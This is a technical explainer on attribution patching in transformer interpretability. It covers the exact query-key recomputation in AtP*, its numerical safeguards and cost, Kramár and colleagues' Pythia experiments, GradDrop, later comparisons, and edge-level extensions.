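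For the key patch, $\bar g$ is 1.9966, so $g_1 - \bar g$ is 0.0034. The weight on the first token falls from 0.99875 to 0.212, which makes $\lambda_1$ about −632. Multiplying $\lambda_1$ by $g_1 - \bar g$ gives −2.15. Ordinary attribution patching instead multiplies 0.0034 by 0.99875 × (−8) = −7.99, which gives −0.027.

If the rest of the model responds linearly to this head, −2.99 and −2.15 are the true effects. The key patch has the smaller effect because it leaves the head without a strong match, so the head spreads its attention and keeps some on the first token.

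### The exact change in a head's output

Writing each $g_{ij}$ as the dot product of the token's value with the gradient at the head's output turns the estimate for a query into

$$\sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\; v_j \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_i} = \Big(\sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\, v_j\Big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_i} = \Delta z_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_i}.$$

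Here $\Delta z_i$ is the exact change in the head's output when the query is patched, because the output is linear in the attention weights. The last expression is the ordinary attribution patching formula for the output node, except that $\Delta z_i$ is the change caused by the patched query alone rather than the whole difference in output between the two prompts. For a key, the same expression is summed over the queries that can attend to it.

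So the query-key fix computes the change in the head's output exactly, then uses a linear approximation for the effect of that change on the rest of the model. Its estimate for a query is about as trustworthy as an attribution patching estimate for the same change in that head's output. It can still be wrong for the same reasons, such as a nonlinear response in a later layer.

Zhang and Wang group AtP\* with corrections that use only the local curvature at the patched component, and they find that local curvature predicts errors poorly. This finding doesn't count against recomputing attention, which doesn't rely on curvature, but their evidence of error further downstream still applies to it.

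Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, arrive at the same two-part calculation from a different starting point. They compute the exact change in a head's output for any change to the scores, then multiply it by one gradient taken after the head. For a single key, their formula reduces to

$$\Delta z = \frac{r_t}{1 + r_t}\,(v_t - z), \qquad r_t = a_t\,(e^{\Delta s_t} - 1),$$

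and the fraction is equal to $\lambda_t$. In the example, $r_1$ is −0.99842, which gives −632 again.

Huang and colleagues tested the approach on edits to token positions. Many models encode position by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on where the token is. The edits rotated some keys as if their tokens had moved by 16 or 128 places. Across 92,160 edits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the predicted change in the model's preference for the right answer had the correct sign about 96% of the time. The average error was 74–83% lower than with an estimate that linearised both the rotation and the softmax, so some of the gain is unrelated to attention weights. The result still supports the fix's assumption that an exact change in the head's output combined with a single gradient predicts the metric well.

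The same formula can compute the joint change in the output when a head's key and value are patched together at one position. This is more accurate than adding two separate scores, because the value's score assumes the clean attention weight, but the key patch changes that weight. The sum therefore leaves out the change in weight times the change in value. Huang and colleagues measured this term in six combinations of model, task and layer, and including it cut the prediction error by more than a factor of nine in each. In one combination, the average error fell from 0.110 to 0.0045.

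### Numerical safeguards

The key estimate in the example is a product of −632 and 0.0034. As the clean weight gets closer to 1, the first number grows and the second shrinks, which invites rounding errors. Algorithm 4 handles most of them by working with log-odds. The log-odds of a weight are

$$d_t = \log\frac{a_t}{1 - a_t},$$

and patching a key simply adds $\Delta s_t$ to them. Applying the sigmoid to the result gives the patched weight. In the example, the log-odds start at 6.69 and fall by 8 to −1.31, and $\sigma(-1.31)$ is 0.212.

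The highest-scoring token's weight is so close to 1 that subtracting it from 1 would lose most of the significant digits. The algorithm avoids this subtraction by taking the token's score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other tokens' scores, which in the example is 8 − log(e + 1) = 6.69.

Another safeguard prevents overflow in the ratio $a'_t / a_t$, which appears in $\lambda_t = e^{d_t}(a'_t/a_t - 1)$. If a patch raises a weight from $e^{-100}$ to nearly 1, the ratio is about $10^{43}$. The largest single-precision number is about $3 \times 10^{38}$, so the calculation would overflow even though $\lambda_t$ itself is just below 1. Algorithm 4 avoids this by adding the logarithms before taking the exponential. It uses different forms of the expression for rising and falling weights, so the exponent inside the brackets is never positive.

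One weak point remains, the subtraction $g_t - \bar g$. If the other tokens share a weight of $10^{-7}$, this difference is about as small as the rounding error of a single-precision number, and $\lambda_t$ can multiply it by ten million. The same algebra offers a way out. Let $\bar g_{-t}$ be the average gradient over the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. Then

$$\lambda_t\,(g_t - \bar g) = (a'_t - a_t)\,(g_t - \bar g_{-t}),$$

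which contains no large factor. In the example it is −0.787 × 2.731 = −2.15. Only the top token needs this form, because no other token can have more than half the weight. Huang and colleagues take similar care in their own code and add up the weights of the other tokens instead of subtracting from 1.

Lower precision is riskier, and language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. The closest bfloat16 number to 0.99875 is 1, so the other two tokens in the example appear to have no weight, and computing $\lambda_1$ requires dividing by zero. The model can still run in bfloat16, but the recomputation needs scores converted to at least single precision before the softmax.

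The code has to handle two cases separately. The first position in a prompt can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1, its log-odds are infinite and its contribution is zero. Tokens hidden by the causal mask have scores of minus infinity on both prompts, so they have to be left out before the scores are subtracted, because the difference would be undefined.

### Cost

The query step takes about as much compute as attention does in one forward pass, and Algorithm 4 takes no more than that. Because a forward pass also includes the MLP layers, Kramár and colleagues estimate that the whole fix takes less compute than two forward passes for all queries and keys. Ordinary attribution patching already takes the equivalent of about four forward passes.

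On short prompts the extra arithmetic is far below this limit. In Chinchilla 70B, the learned matrices in one layer take about 805 million multiplications per token. On a 1,024-token prompt, computing the scores and averaging the values add at most 17 million per token, or 2%. The fix repeats these two steps a few times, which adds a few per cent to a forward pass. The share grows with prompt length, and at about 49,000 tokens the two steps take as many multiplications as the learned matrices.

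Memory is more likely to be a problem. The same prompt has 67 million attention weights per layer, which take up 268 megabytes in single precision, or 21 gigabytes for all 80 layers. The gradients on the weights and the patched scores need as much again. Processing one layer at a time and keeping only each node's final score avoids storing all of this. GradDrop, the other correction in AtP\*, repeats the backward pass with altered gradients but can reuse the changes in the attention weights.

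### Fused attention and shared keys

The formulas above require access to the attention weights. But many models run attention through a fused kernel, a single GPU program that computes scores, softmax and weighted average in blocks. Triton's tutorial *Fused Attention* implements the best-known design, FlashAttention. Such a kernel returns the head's output without storing the full matrix of weights, so neither the weights nor their gradients can be read. The simplest fix is to switch the model to "eager" attention, which uses separate matrix operations and produces the weights. Huang and colleagues did this for their tests of position edits.

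The switch is unnecessary because of the equivalence with the head's output. For the queries, the researcher calls the same kernel again with the noise queries, the clean keys and the clean values. Subtracting the clean output gives $\Delta z_i$ for every position, and its dot product with the gradient at the output gives the estimate. For the keys, the researcher rebuilds the scores block by block from the saved queries and keys, then computes the gradients as $g_{ij} = v_j \cdot \partial\mathcal L/\partial z_i$ and their average as $\bar g_i = z_i \cdot \partial\mathcal L/\partial z_i$.

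In many recent models, several query heads share one key head. *Sparse Query Attention (SQA)* (2025) describes this arrangement, grouped-query attention, as a compromise that saves memory with little loss of quality. In a model with 32 query heads and 8 key heads, four query heads share each key head. The researcher then has to decide whether a node is the stored key vector or the key as used by one query head. Patching the stored vector affects all four heads, so the estimate is the sum of four contributions, which may partly cancel. If the node is the key as used by one head, the estimate includes only that head's contribution.

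*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses the narrower definition for its activation patching. It recomputes one head's attention scores with the image keys from the other prompt, while the three heads that share those keys still use the original ones. The true effect differs between the two definitions, so the estimate and the check must use the same one. Checking a single-head estimate by overwriting the stored key would make a correct estimate look wrong.

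### Modified scores and extra terms in the softmax

Some models alter the scores before the softmax, and the recomputation has to make the same changes. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* includes two examples. One family of GPT-2 models divides the scores by the layer number, so scores in the twelfth layer are divided by 12. Leaving out this factor would make attention look far more saturated than it is. In GPT-Neo, local attention layers use a 256-token window, so a key in those layers contributes only to queries within that distance.

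If a query or key was saved before its position rotation, the recomputation has to apply that rotation before taking the dot product. The same holds for normalisation in models that normalise queries and keys after computing them.

Other models cap their scores, for example with

$$\tilde s = c \tanh(s / c),$$

which keeps every score between $-c$ and $c$. The derivation of Algorithm 4 still holds if $\Delta s_t$ is the change in the capped score, because the cap treats each score separately. With $c$ = 50, a score of 8 becomes 7.93 and a score of 80 becomes 46.1. The cap flattens out at large scores and weakens the gradient there, in addition to the softmax. The fix removes this error as well, since it evaluates the cap exactly.

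A learned sink is a trainable number that some models add to the softmax as if it were the score of one more token. It has no value vector, so the weight a head puts on it adds nothing to the head's output, and the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1. The simplest way to handle it is to treat it as a token with a fixed score and a gradient of zero, which leaves all the formulas unchanged. Leaving it out gives wrong results. If the head in the example also had a sink with a score of 6, the estimate for the first key would be −1.76, but code that ignored the sink would still return −2.15.

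The recomputation needs no change for gated attention. The gate multiplies the head's output after the weighted average, and patching a query or key in the same layer doesn't affect the gate. The gradient on the attention weights already includes the gate as a constant factor.

### Testing the recomputation

The fix makes no approximation until after it computes the attention weights, so a unit test can check those weights to within rounding error. The test runs the model on the clean prompt with the query at one head and position overwritten by its noise value, then compares that head's attention weights at that position with the recomputed ones. When a key is overwritten instead, the test compares the weights of every query from that position onward. If the recomputation omits a scale factor, cap, sink or rotation, the weights will not match.

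If a head's attention hardly changes under the patch, faulty code that returns the clean weights will pass the test. A saturated head whose attention moves to another token is a better choice. Checking several layers can also catch errors in layer-dependent scaling. With fused attention, the head's outputs can be compared instead of its attention weights.

Algorithm 4 needs its own test, because correct weights don't guarantee a correct sum. On a ten-token prompt, the direct method is fast enough to compute every key's estimate, and its results should match Algorithm 4's. If the clean prompt is also used as the noise prompt, the estimate for every node should be zero.

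Another test compares the fix with ordinary attribution patching on very small changes, where the two should nearly agree. Reducing the score changes in the query example to a hundredth of their size gives −0.000435 with the fix and −0.000408 without it. At a thousandth, the gap shrinks from about 6% to less than 1%. If the gap doesn't shrink, the gradients or the signs are probably wrong.

None of these tests compares the estimate with the true effect. The two can differ even without a bug, because the gradient after the head is still an approximation when every recomputed attention weight is correct.

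### Available code

An independent GitHub repository, koayon/atp_star, implements the method of Kramár and colleagues in PyTorch with NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's activations. Its progress list has separate entries for the query-key fix and for GPU optimisation with the fast key method, Algorithm 4. It also lists testing, reproducing the paper's results and separating the code from GPT-2. The repository has no published releases. Anyone who adopts it should check which key method the code runs and apply the tests above to their own model, especially if that model shares keys between heads or modifies its attention scores.

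The notebook accompanying Nanda's original post is a simpler starting point. It runs ordinary attribution patching on GPT-2 Small and compares the results with activation patching. Adding the query step takes little more than one extra attention call per layer, and the key step is a short function that uses the formulas above.

Other published code is less helpful for this correction. Zhang and Wang released the code for their comparison of methods, but they left out AtP\* because they score whole attention heads, while the fix scores queries and keys separately. Zhang and colleagues ran AtP\* as a baseline on Gemma-2-9B, but only on MLP neurons. The query-key fix doesn't apply to neurons, so the baseline's results reflect GradDrop alone.

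## How much the query-key fix recovers

Kramár and colleagues tested ordinary attribution patching, attribution patching with the query-key fix, and full AtP\* against exhaustive activation patching. On attention nodes, the fix accounted for most of the improvement they observed. They report this in plots of ranks and compute, but give no percentage of missed nodes recovered. How much the plots show depends on which nodes the prompts could test and how the team scored each ranking.

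### Models, nodes and prompts

The experiments used four openly released language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 40 attention heads, and each head has four nodes (query, key, value and output), so every token position adds 5,760 attention nodes.

Three of the tests each used a single pair of prompts. The city pair is the one about Barcelona and Beijing. In the name pair's clean prompt, Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives a drink to someone, and the right continuation is Jessica. In the noise prompt, a third person, Ashley, gives the drink, and the continuation is Michael. The random pair is two unrelated snippets from the Pile, a large training dataset, chosen so that Pythia-410M predicted the next token well on both. A fourth test repeated the name task with every ordered choice of three names out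 of six, which makes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 pairs.

Attention in these models is causal, so an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Before the first token where the two prompts differ, every activation is the same on both, and patching it changes nothing. This leaves only the nodes from that token onward to find.

| Prompt pair | Token positions | Positions from the first difference onward | Attention nodes at those positions, Pythia-12B |
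|---|---|---|---|
| City | 7 | 4 | 23,040 |
| Name | 15 | 5 | 28,800 |
| Random | 13 | 12 | 69,120 |

The prompts in the name pair are identical until the name of the person who gives the drink, so the key at "Jessica" is the same in both. The key's true and estimated effects are therefore exactly zero, even though a head that copies the answer from "Jessica" relies on it. The pair can show whether a method finds the queries that direct such a head, but not whether it would find the keys at the names being copied.

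Checking a ranking against the truth takes one forward pass per node. That is up to 28,800 passes for the name pair in Pythia-12B, and about 3.5 million for 120 pairs that diverge at the same point. Kramár and colleagues say they tested so few sets of prompts because the check takes so much computation.

### Counting forward passes

Kramár and colleagues count the forward passes for both estimation and verification. They compare the total needed to find the $K$ largest true effects with that of an oracle, which would know the true order and need exactly $K$ passes.

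Suppose a method places the three most important nodes at ranks 1, 2 and 400. Not counting the passes used to compute the estimates, finding the most important node takes 1 pass and finding the top two takes 2, but finding all three takes 400, about 133 times the oracle's 3. One badly ranked node determines the number of passes for every $K$ that includes it, until the search has to go past its rank to find other nodes.

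For this reason, Kramár and colleagues also plot the compute needed to find 90% of the top $K$ nodes. On the city and name pairs in Pythia-12B, this plot showed that AtP\* still ranked only a small minority of nodes badly.

To compare methods across model sizes, they condense each cost curve into one number, the relative cost. It is the average over all $K$ of the method's cost divided by the oracle's, taken on a log scale and with weight $1/K$:

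$$\log R = \frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K} \log\big(C_K / K\big)}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}$$

Here $C_K$ is the cost of finding the top $K$ nodes, and $R$ is 1 for the oracle. In the example, $R$ is 2.4. If the method had put the most important node at rank 400 and the other two at ranks 1 and 2, $R$ would be 271. Both rankings misplace one node out of three, so the relative cost $R$ can't be converted into a share of nodes found.

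### The rank plots

The clearest evidence for the fix comes from the attention nodes of Pythia-12B on the city pair. Kramár and colleagues plotted each node's true rank against its estimated rank. A perfect method would put every node on the diagonal, and false negatives lie far from it.

The plots colour each query and key by the largest change that patching it causes in any attention weight. These colours are the evidence that many nodes missed by ordinary attribution patching do change where a head attends when patched.

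The colours alone don't establish that saturation was the cause, because a weight that falls from 0.5 to zero also counts as a large change, and the linear estimate tends to be too big in that case. The plot with the query-key fix is stronger evidence, because the fix only makes the softmax exact and leaves the prompts, the metric and the gradients after the attention weights unchanged. If a query moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the linear approximation of the softmax had underestimated its effect. Value and output nodes keep their old estimates and change rank only when queries or keys overtake them.

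A third plot adds GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues conclude that both corrections reduce false negatives and that most of the improvement here comes from the query-key fix. They don't count the false negatives in each plot, so "most" describes only how the points look. Researchers can't use it to work out how many queries and keys a run with the fix will still miss.

### GradDrop's share

GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer's output at a time, recomputes every node's estimate each time, and averages the absolute values over all the layers. It is meant for nodes whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. For these nodes, a small error in either effect can reduce the estimate to nearly zero.

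For a model with $L$ layers, the averaged estimate for one pair of prompts is

$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|,$$

where $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the node's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose a node has a direct effect of 1.00 and an effect of −0.90 through one later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, giving −0.99, its total estimate is 0.01. In a 36-layer model, GradDrop then gives 0 with the node's own layer blocked, 1.00 with the later layer blocked, and 0.01 with each of the other 34 blocked. The average is 1.34 / 35 = 0.038. That is nearly four times the original estimate and could move the node much higher in the ranking, but it is less than half the true effect.

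GradDrop can't replace the query-key fix. A query affects the model's output only through its own head's softmax, so if that softmax is saturated, all 36 estimates contain the same near-zero factor, and averaging them doesn't recover the effect. AtP\* therefore applies GradDrop to estimates that already include the exact attention weights.

The query-key fix leaves the estimates for MLP neurons unchanged, so any improvement there comes from GradDrop alone. On the city pair, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives among Pythia-12B's neurons. To check whether cancellation explained three of these, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. A ratio above 1 means the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, as cancellation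 between them requires. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation that hid it must have been between indirect paths.

GradDrop is also the part of AtP\* that takes the most compute. It needs one backward pass per layer, which for Pythia-12B is equivalent to about 72 forward passes, or 37 if the code reuses intermediate results. These extra passes raise the relative cost sharply, because that metric gives the most weight to the first few nodes. With a perfect ranking in both cases, a search for the thousand largest effects has a relative cost of about 1.6 if the estimates take 4 forward passes, and about 6 if they take 76.

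Kramár and colleagues warn that AtP\* looks worse in their summary charts than attribution patching with the query-key fix alone. The full compute curves are a better guide for anyone who plans to verify hundreds of nodes, because an extra 72 passes hardly matter at that scale and one badly ranked node can add thousands more.

### Random text and many prompts

The city and name pairs may make the method look more effective than it is. Each pair changes only one detail of the text, so the patches affect a fairly specific part of the model. On the random pair, where almost every token differs, attribution patching and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective. Kramár and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the methods don't depend on a carefully matched noise prompt. However, they tested only one random pair, and they selected it for low loss.

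On the 120 name pairs, attribution patching still did well, especially with the query-key fix. GradDrop helped less than on single pairs. Whether two effects cancel tends to depend on the prompts, so a node whose effects cancel on one pair often gets a reasonable estimate on others and still shows up in the average.

Averaging over prompt pairs is less likely to help with saturation. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one name will probably do the same when the names change, so the gradient would understate its query's effect on every pair. Kramár and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their advice. For attention nodes, they recommend full AtP\* on a single pair and attribution patching with only the query-key fix on a larger set of pairs. For neurons on a larger set, they consider ordinary attribution patching sufficient.

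Averaging over many pairs also changes what counts as a miss. In a few instances, Kramár and colleagues saw nodes that mattered for only one name. Such a node has a small average effect, so a method can rank it low without being penalised. The results for the 120 pairs are therefore not a reliable guide to how a model handles one specific input.

### What the original experiments leave open

All of these comparisons concern how the estimates rank the nodes. Kramár and colleagues present no evidence on how closely the estimates match the sizes of the true effects, because they assume that the researcher will measure the top nodes anyway. A query that moves from rank 20,000 to rank 50 counts as a success even if its estimate is still wrong by a factor of three. These results therefore give little support for reporting the estimates without verifying them.

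They also didn't measure how common false positives are. In principle the fix should remove some, since the linear approximation can also overestimate the change in an attention weight. This would shorten the search slightly, and the cost curves would include that reduction without showing that it came from fewer false positives.

To calculate a recovery percentage, a researcher would need to choose how many of the largest true effects count as important and how far down the ranking to look. The same data would then give the share of important queries and keys found with and without the fix. Kramár and colleagues chose cost curves because these cover all values of $K$, but the curves for attention nodes mix queries and keys with values and outputs, whose estimates the fix doesn't change. An improvement in the curve therefore understates or overstates the gain for queries and keys, depending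 on which nodes the search took longest to find.

A further limitation is that all four models belong to one family, and none shares keys between heads, as many newer models do. The single prompt pairs have at most 15 tokens. Kramár and colleagues think it likely that the results transfer to other language models, but say they can't rule out qualitatively different behaviour, particularly in the largest models or in unusual architectures. The arithmetic of the softmax will be the same in any model that uses one, but models may differ in how many heads are saturated, how often a patch redirects them, and how much of the remaining error lies elsewhere.

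Kramár and colleagues saw the unexplained drop in performance under denoising when they compared the true and estimated ranks of attention nodes in Pythia-12B on the name task. They used three metrics, and the choice of metric made little difference under noising.

The recomputed attention weights are exact in both directions, so the additional error probably comes from the gradients after the weights, from GradDrop, or from the value and output nodes. The comparison covers only full AtP\*, so it can't separate these possibilities. In a denoising analysis, the fix should still correct the softmax step, but the ranking may not be as good as in the noising experiments.

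### A later test on head outputs

Zhang and Wang report what looks like the missing recovery figure. Their main comparison leaves out AtP\*, but an appendix includes a version they wrote from Kramár and colleagues' description. On Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, the error for attention heads fell from 4.4% with ordinary attribution patching to 2.9% with their version, a reduction of 34%. The 95% confidence intervals, 3.6–5.2% and 2.2–3.6%, meet at 3.6%. Because both methods ran on the same prompts, a paired comparison could well show a clearer difference.

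But the reduction doesn't measure the effect of the query-key fix, because Zhang and Wang scored head outputs, and the original fix doesn't change the estimates for those. If their version of the fix had matched the original, any difference between the two error rates would have been due to GradDrop.

Their description suggests that their version of AtP\* didn't match the original. They write that its first part "linearizes the softmax backward pass", whereas the original fix replaces a linear approximation with an exact calculation. A backward pass is already linear, so it is unclear what their code changes. They also describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes under the patch, but the original blocks gradients through each layer in turn, regardless of the patch.

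The reported compute supports the same conclusion. Zhang and Wang list AtP\* as needing the same compute as ordinary attribution patching, but the original GradDrop would need 24 extra backward passes on Pythia-410M, one for each layer, or about 12 with reuse.

A head's output can affect the queries and keys of later layers, and the gradient for that part of its effect passes through those layers' softmaxes. Changing the backward pass there would change the estimate for the earlier head, which might explain the improvement. The result may therefore be evidence that a modified softmax gradient improves estimates for nodes further upstream, which the original fix isn't meant to do. Without the details of the modification, this is a guess.

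The error measure is also poorly suited to tracking false negatives. The 4.4% is close to the 4.1% that Zhang and Wang report elsewhere as the median error across heads and prompts for the same model. Their main measure, which covers only the five heads with the largest true effects, gives an error of 68.65% for Pythia-410M on factual prompts. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the two measures use different denominators. But a median describes a typical head, so it can miss changes in false negatives, which are by definition atypical. It could fall by a third without any important head moving up the ranking, or stay the same while the worst misses disappeared.

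Zhang and colleagues' correction for neuron estimates in Gemma-2-9B reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with simply verifying the largest estimates, but it barely changed recall. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so a researcher would have identified almost the same neurons with either.

Zhang and Wang's table also includes neurons, although they restrict the AtP\* comparison to attention heads in the text. The error for neurons fell from 35.2% to 33.8%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The original query-key fix can't have caused this change either.

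### Tests closer to the softmax

Edin and colleagues examined the softmax more directly, in Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset. They developed a modified softmax gradient and compared it with the effect of removing attention scores. They didn't patch queries or keys from another prompt, or test the exact recomputation in AtP\*.

They looked for cases where at least two tokens had attention weights above 0.01 and affected the output in nearly the same way. Then they removed the two largest scores, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, because removing one score mostly shifted the head's weight to the other token. Ordinary gradients underestimated the joint effect, and the modified gradient approximated it better.

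This is weak evidence of how many false negatives the query-key fix recovers, because the two corrections estimate different effects. The fix estimates the effect of changing one query or key. If another token with the same information takes over the attention weight, that single change has little effect, so an accurate estimate should also be small. Edin and colleagues deliberately selected cases of this kind. A method that gave high estimates in these cases would match their joint measurement but would be less accurate when compared with activation patching of single nodes.

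Their result shows that a low estimate after the fix can mean either that the head doesn't depend on the query or key, or that it has another source for the same information. Exact attention weights can't distinguish the two when only one node changes at a time.

The position edits by Huang and colleagues come closer to testing the fix, but they rotated existing keys instead of replacing them with keys from another prompt. Huang and colleagues also measured errors in the size of the effects, so their figures don't show how many important queries and keys would have moved up a ranking.

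## What the query-key fix leaves unrepaired

The query-key fix is exact only as far as the attention weights, so nonlinearities in later layers can still distort its estimates. These include the softmaxes of later heads, which can make attribution patching miss a component in an earlier layer even when the fix identifies the key that the component writes to.

### A previous-token head behind an induction head

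*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Nadia Petrov" and later says "Nadia" again, the second head, called the induction head, attends from the second "Nadia" to "Petrov" and copies it, which makes "Petrov" more likely as the next token.

To find "Petrov", the induction head needs information about the token before it. The first head of the pair, a previous-token head, attends at each position to the token just before and copies information about that token into the residual stream. The induction head's key at "Petrov" therefore carries the information that "Nadia" came before. The query doesn't depend on the earlier head in this way, because the current token is "Nadia" itself. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) notes that this is why the earlier head in ordinary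 language models contributes mainly to the key.

Suppose the first mention in a noise prompt is "Clara Petrov", the induction head puts 0.999 of its weight on "Petrov" in the clean prompt, and patching in the noise key lowers the attention score by 10. With the numbers from the earlier two-token example, this patch raises the negative log probability of "Petrov" by 1.91. Suppose also that the previous-token head accounts for 8 units of the 10-unit drop in attention score and affects the output only through this key. Patching its output at "Petrov" then lowers the induction head's weight on "Petrov" from 0.999 to 0.251.

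| Patched node | True effect | Attribution patching | With the query-key fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head's key at "Petrov" | 1.91 | 0.020 | 1.91 |
| Previous-token head's output at "Petrov" | 1.50 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Previous-token head's value at the first "Nadia" | 1.50 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The fix corrects the key's score but leaves the previous-token head's estimates 94 times too small. Saturation in a head doesn't shrink the gradients of its own value and output nodes, but the previous-token head's gradients also pass through the induction head's saturated softmax. The estimates for the previous-token head's queries and keys are too small for the same reason. The fix computes their effect on that head's attention exactly, but then multiplies it by a gradient that the induction head has already shrunk.

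A researcher who verifies the top of this ranking will find the induction head and its key, but no explanation of how "Nadia" got into the key.

A single earlier head can plausibly control this much of a score. *Induction in Both Directions* split the attention scores of induction heads by upstream component in six masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens. The contribution in which one earlier pathway supplied both the query and the key reached 2.7 to 8.3 units, while every other contribution stayed below 2.4. These models build their queries differently from ordinary next-token language models, so the figures are only a rough guide to the latter.

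Head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small (head 11 in layer 4) is also a suggestive case. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines it as a previous-token head that writes into the key of induction head 5.5. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching badly underestimates head 4.11 on sentences where the model has to work out who receives an object. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but the estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th.

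Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, one that detects repeated tokens. They didn't test whether saturated attention in later heads caused the underestimate. It occurs where the induction example predicts one, but other nonlinearities could produce it too. It is also much milder than in the example, perhaps because the head has other routes to the output or because the later heads are less saturated.

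Previous-token heads contribute to induction by directing another head's attention. Most other upstream components probably depend less on later attention weights, as freezing tests by Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest. They also cite a 2026 result by Cheng and colleagues on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Freezing all attention scores made steering a model's refusals only 8.83% less effective.

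### Scoring edges instead of nodes

An edge is the direct connection from one node to a later one. To measure an edge's true effect, the researcher gives only the later node the earlier node's noise value, keeps everything between them at its clean value, and reruns the rest of the model. Edge attribution patching estimates this effect with a dot product between the change the earlier node makes to the residual stream and the gradient at the later node's input.

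For an edge into a query or key, that gradient again passes through the softmax. Kramár and colleagues describe in an appendix how to replace it with an exact recomputation for each edge. Let $\Delta r_t$ be the change that the earlier node makes to the residual stream at position $t$, scaled by the clean run's normalisation factor. An edge into the key at $t$ then changes that key's score, for each query from $t$ onward, by

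$$\Delta s_{it} = \frac{q_i \cdot (W_K\, \Delta r_t)}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Algorithm 4 converts these score changes into an estimate, just as it does for a patched key. In the example, the edge from the previous-token head to the induction head's key has a score change of −8, and its estimate is 1.50, which is correct.

The normalisation before the head remains approximate. The formula above holds the normalisation's scaling factor fixed, while an ordinary gradient would linearise it. Kramár and colleagues compared the two approaches in a toy model consisting only of normalisation. Except in unusual cases, fixing the factor was more accurate when the clean and noise vectors were more than 60 degrees apart, and it was often less accurate when they were close together. One head usually changes the residual stream only a little, so this choice should matter much less than how the softmax is handled.

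#### What the edge version costs

The extra cost comes from having to compute a separate score change for every query that can see the key. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, a key is visible to $(T+1)/2$ queries on average. The researcher can multiply the clean queries by the key matrix in advance, and each edge then needs $(T+1)/2$ dot products where ordinary edge attribution patching needs one. On long prompts it is cheaper to compute the change in the key first and compare that shorter vector with each query. With $d$ for the width of the residual stream, the multiplier for edges into queries and keys is

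$$\min\left(\frac{T+1}{2},\; d_k\Big(1 + \frac{T+1}{2d}\Big)\right).$$

For a 15-token prompt, the multiplier is 8. In Chinchilla 70B, where $d$ is 8,192 and $d_k$ is 128, the second method takes less compute than the first from about 260 tokens, and at 1,024 tokens the multiplier is 136.

On a 1,024-token prompt, that model has about 26.5 billion edges from head outputs to later queries and keys. Scoring them all with ordinary edge attribution patching takes about as many multiplications as 3.3 forward passes, and the exact recomputation raises this to about 450. On the 15-token prompt, the total is about 26 forward passes of that length. Both totals are well above the node version's limit of two forward passes, but far below the roughly 26.5 billion needed to measure every edge directly on the longer prompt.

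Many analyses don't need all the edges. Once a key has passed verification, the researcher can score only the edges that lead into it. This takes almost no compute, since a key in the 40th layer of Chinchilla has only 39 × 64 = 2,496 earlier heads at its position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) similarly looks for the upstream components that make a head attend to one particular token. It reports that an earlier version of its method used a linear substitute for attention, which introduced spurious components. Linearising attention can therefore add false positives to such a trace as well as hide components.

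#### What edge scores can still miss

The edge version repairs only the softmax at the end of the edge. If the induction head's output feeds another saturated head, the gradient at that output is too small, so the estimates for the induction head's key and for the edge into it are too small as well.

A saturated softmax can also make the true effect small. Suppose two earlier heads each supply 5 of the 10 units in the example. Patching either one alone leaves the induction head with 0.87 of its weight on "Petrov" and raises the metric by only 0.26, while patching both raises it by 1.91. An exact edge score would correctly be 0.26 for each head, so the researcher has to patch both at once to discover their larger joint effect.

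#### Saturated neurons

MLP neurons can hide upstream components in the same way. GELU, a common activation function, is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. If a neuron's input is −4 on the clean prompt and an upstream component's noise value raises it to 2, the neuron's output rises from about 0 to 1.95. The slope at −4 is about −0.0005, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.003, which is far too small and has the wrong sign.

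For an edge into a neuron, Kramár and colleagues propose estimating the change in the neuron's input linearly, applying the activation function exactly, and using the gradient only from the neuron's output onward. This needs no extra multiplications if each neuron is a node. If a whole MLP layer is one node, every edge into it requires a calculation for each neuron, which adds substantially to the computation on short prompts. On long prompts, the edges into queries and keys account for most of the computation anyway.

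Storage is a bigger obstacle with single-neuron nodes. By Kramár and colleagues' formula, the full set of edge estimates for Chinchilla would be 79 times the size of its MLP weights, so the code should keep only the largest ones.

#### Has anyone tested it?

No published work appears to have tested the edge version's accuracy. Kramár and colleagues give formulas for the compute it needs and plot them for four Pythia models, but say only that it "may provide further improvement". The feature list for the independent code in *atp star* doesn't include an edge version.

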